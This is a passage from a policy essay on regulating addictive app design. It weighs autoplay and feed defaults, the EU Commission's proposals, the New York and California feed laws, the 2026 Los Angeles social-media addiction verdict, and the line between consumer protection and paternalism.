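The evidence on defaults is more useful. In the Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day. Often, fewer than 2% of minors use optional safety tools on social media. If autoplay stayed on by default and 2% of viewers turned it off, each watching 21 minutes less, average viewing would fall by about 25 seconds a day. If it were off by default and half of viewers turned it back on, as about half of the experiment's participants planned to do, average viewing would fall by more than ten minutes a day. These estimates are rough, but somewhat different assumptions would still leave a large difference.

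Some of those ten minutes would be television that people wanted to watch, so a fall in viewing is not a benefit in itself. The better argument for turning such features off by default is that users can more easily correct the setting when it doesn't suit them. Someone who likes autoplay will notice within one episode that it is off and can turn it on if the switch is on the screen, while someone who would be better off without it may never think to look for a switch.

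A compromise would be to prompt users to choose. The Australian bill on feeds would do this with two equally prominent buttons, and the user's answer would last until they changed it. This wouldn't suit every feature, because users faced with a dozen such questions when they open a new app would tend to click through without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

The Commission's positions are hard to reconcile. In July it told Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, although the law it was enforcing mentions neither feature. In November it proposed a law that names such features but would only require businesses to let users switch them off. There is a case for treating Meta differently, because the July demand concerns two platforms whose internal data the Commission has studied, while the proposal would cover every business in the EU. Meta's lawyers will probably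 still cite the proposal in its defence.

The think tank ITIF (2026) rejects addictive design as a category. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that such design features cause one. He adds that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any engaging medium, including books and television.

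Grady is right that heavy use alone proves nothing, but a law can address features that people struggle to control without treating them as causes of a disease. Allcott and colleagues suggest testing whether people would choose in advance not to have a feature that they use in the moment. This test requires no diagnosis, and it also distinguishes most books from most streak features. The act would be easier to apply fairly if it included a test like this.

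### Stricter rules for minors

The Commission has been less hesitant about defaults for children. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act recommend turning off autoplay, streaks and notifications by default. In September 2026 it also proposed the EU KIDS Act. Neither this proposal nor the Digital Fairness Act is law yet. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

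Several rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act apply only if a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor. The act doesn't require businesses to collect more data to find out, and it leaves age checks to the proposed KIDS Act. Without reliable checks, a company could treat a 14-year-old as an adult because it had never asked their age. But such checks may also require adults to prove their age and give up some privacy.

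### New York and California

Some American states go further and regulate the ranking itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a similar California law, both passed in 2024, prohibit social media companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. They also restrict notifications at night. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, who published a first draft of the rules in September 2025, completes them.

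The legal definition of an "addictive feed" is based on personalisation and has little to do with addiction. Broadly, it covers any feed that selects user-generated posts using information about the viewer or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts they follow. A feed based on a teenager's own survey answers about what was worth her time could therefore count as addictive, while an endless list of the most popular videos would not. The advantage is that an outsider can check whether a feed meets the definition without measuring anyone's self-control, but personalisation is only one of the things that keep people scrolling.

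The constitutional dispute is about whether a ranking is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as protected expression, but left open whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand against a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so NetChoice couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. It did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

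Most real feeds fall between the two kinds the Supreme Court described. In the simplified formula by Thorburn and colleagues, the penalties for clickbait and low-quality news reflect the company's view of what is worth showing, while predicted likes and dwell time mostly reflect the user's behaviour. A company that wants constitutional protection therefore has reason to emphasise its own judgement, but this could be awkward in a lawsuit over harm, where it would rather argue that users got what they chose.

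### The trials of 2026

American courts have also considered compulsive design without relying on any special law. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman sued several companies, claiming that she became addicted to their platforms as a child and that this damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on the platforms' design because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. TikTok settled before the trial.

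On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury found each company's negligence to be a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on every question, one more than California requires in civil cases, according to Good Morning America. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

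Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google responded that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, so this outcome isn't final either. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October.

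The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about failing to protect children from predators. That case is sometimes mistakenly counted as another verdict on addictive design.

The damages in Los Angeles are tiny for companies of this size. The verdict matters mainly because others are bringing similar claims and because a trial can make internal documents public. It is limited evidence about design in general, because the jurors decided what had happened to one young woman, and another jury could reach a different conclusion about another user of the same app.

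### Which effects are large enough to prove

It is easiest to show that a design swayed a particular person when the design is a dark pattern. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive designs raised acceptance of a data protection plan from 11% to 42%. If everyone who would accept the plain offer would also accept the aggressive one, about 74% of the people who accepted the aggressive offer (31 of every 42) did so because of the design. A court could fairly conclude that the design had probably swayed any given person in that group.

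Lawsuits are a poor way to deal with small effects on very many people, which is the form that harm from feeds is likely to take. Suppose a feature raises the share of teenagers with a serious sleep problem from 10% to 12%. Among ten million teenagers, that would be 200,000 extra cases, but only one in six of those with a sleep problem would have it because of the feature. If a court required each of them to prove that the feature probably caused their problem, and they had no other evidence, they would all lose. In practice, a jury can hear evidence about the individual as well as the average, and the "substantial factor" test in Los Angeles did not require the platforms to be the only cause.

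Articles 34 and 35 suit such effects better, because the regulator only has to consider the risk across all users, and the company, which holds the data, has to assess it. A regulator could copy a TikTok account's history, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and count how many videos about sadness each copy is shown after one is played. It could then require TikTok to show that its safeguards reduce that number.

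The evidence for the Commission's proposed remedies is uneven. Only one small experiment supports turning off autoplay, although its result was clear. The phone-limit experiment doesn't show how much endless scrolling contributes to overuse. Breaks at night could backfire, as the "sleep reminder" campaign on a short-video platform did.

Article 35 requires measures to be effective, so the Commission could ask for proof that they work. TikTok could give a random tenth of its users a version without endless scrolling for six months and let outside researchers check the results. The Commission would then know whether the change helps before imposing it on everyone, and TikTok would have a fair chance to show that it doesn't.

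### Where protection becomes paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Banning a false "only one left" label isn't paternalistic, because hardly anyone wants a shop to deceive them and shoppers can still buy whatever they like. The same goes for banning countdowns on refusal screens. These rules protect people's decisions, and the case for them is as strong for adults as for children.

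Turning a feature off by default is only mildly paternalistic if people can turn it back on with one tap. Removing endless scrolling altogether is more paternalistic, since about 42% of participants in the phone-limit experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and some of them may enjoy an endless feed. Wall's argument that an extra option can set back a person's autonomy gives some support for removing endless scrolling, but only for people who would have preferred not to have it. A law that removes it for everyone also takes it away from people for whom it isn't a problem.

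The American laws let parents decide whether a minor can have a personalised feed. This is easier to defend for a nine-year-old than for a 17-year-old, who may have good reasons to want a feed that her parents would refuse, for instance if it is where she finds other gay teenagers. The laws protect children least when their parents agree without reading the request.

The demand that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" is the hardest to judge. An adult can't undo such a change unless Meta keeps the old ranking as an option. Meta would also have to replace engagement with something like survey answers or the quality of posts, and a regulator who preferred one of these would be influencing what millions of adults read. The Commission could avoid much of this problem by requiring Meta to offer at least one personalised ranking with a different aim, explain each in a sentence,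 and ask people which they want.
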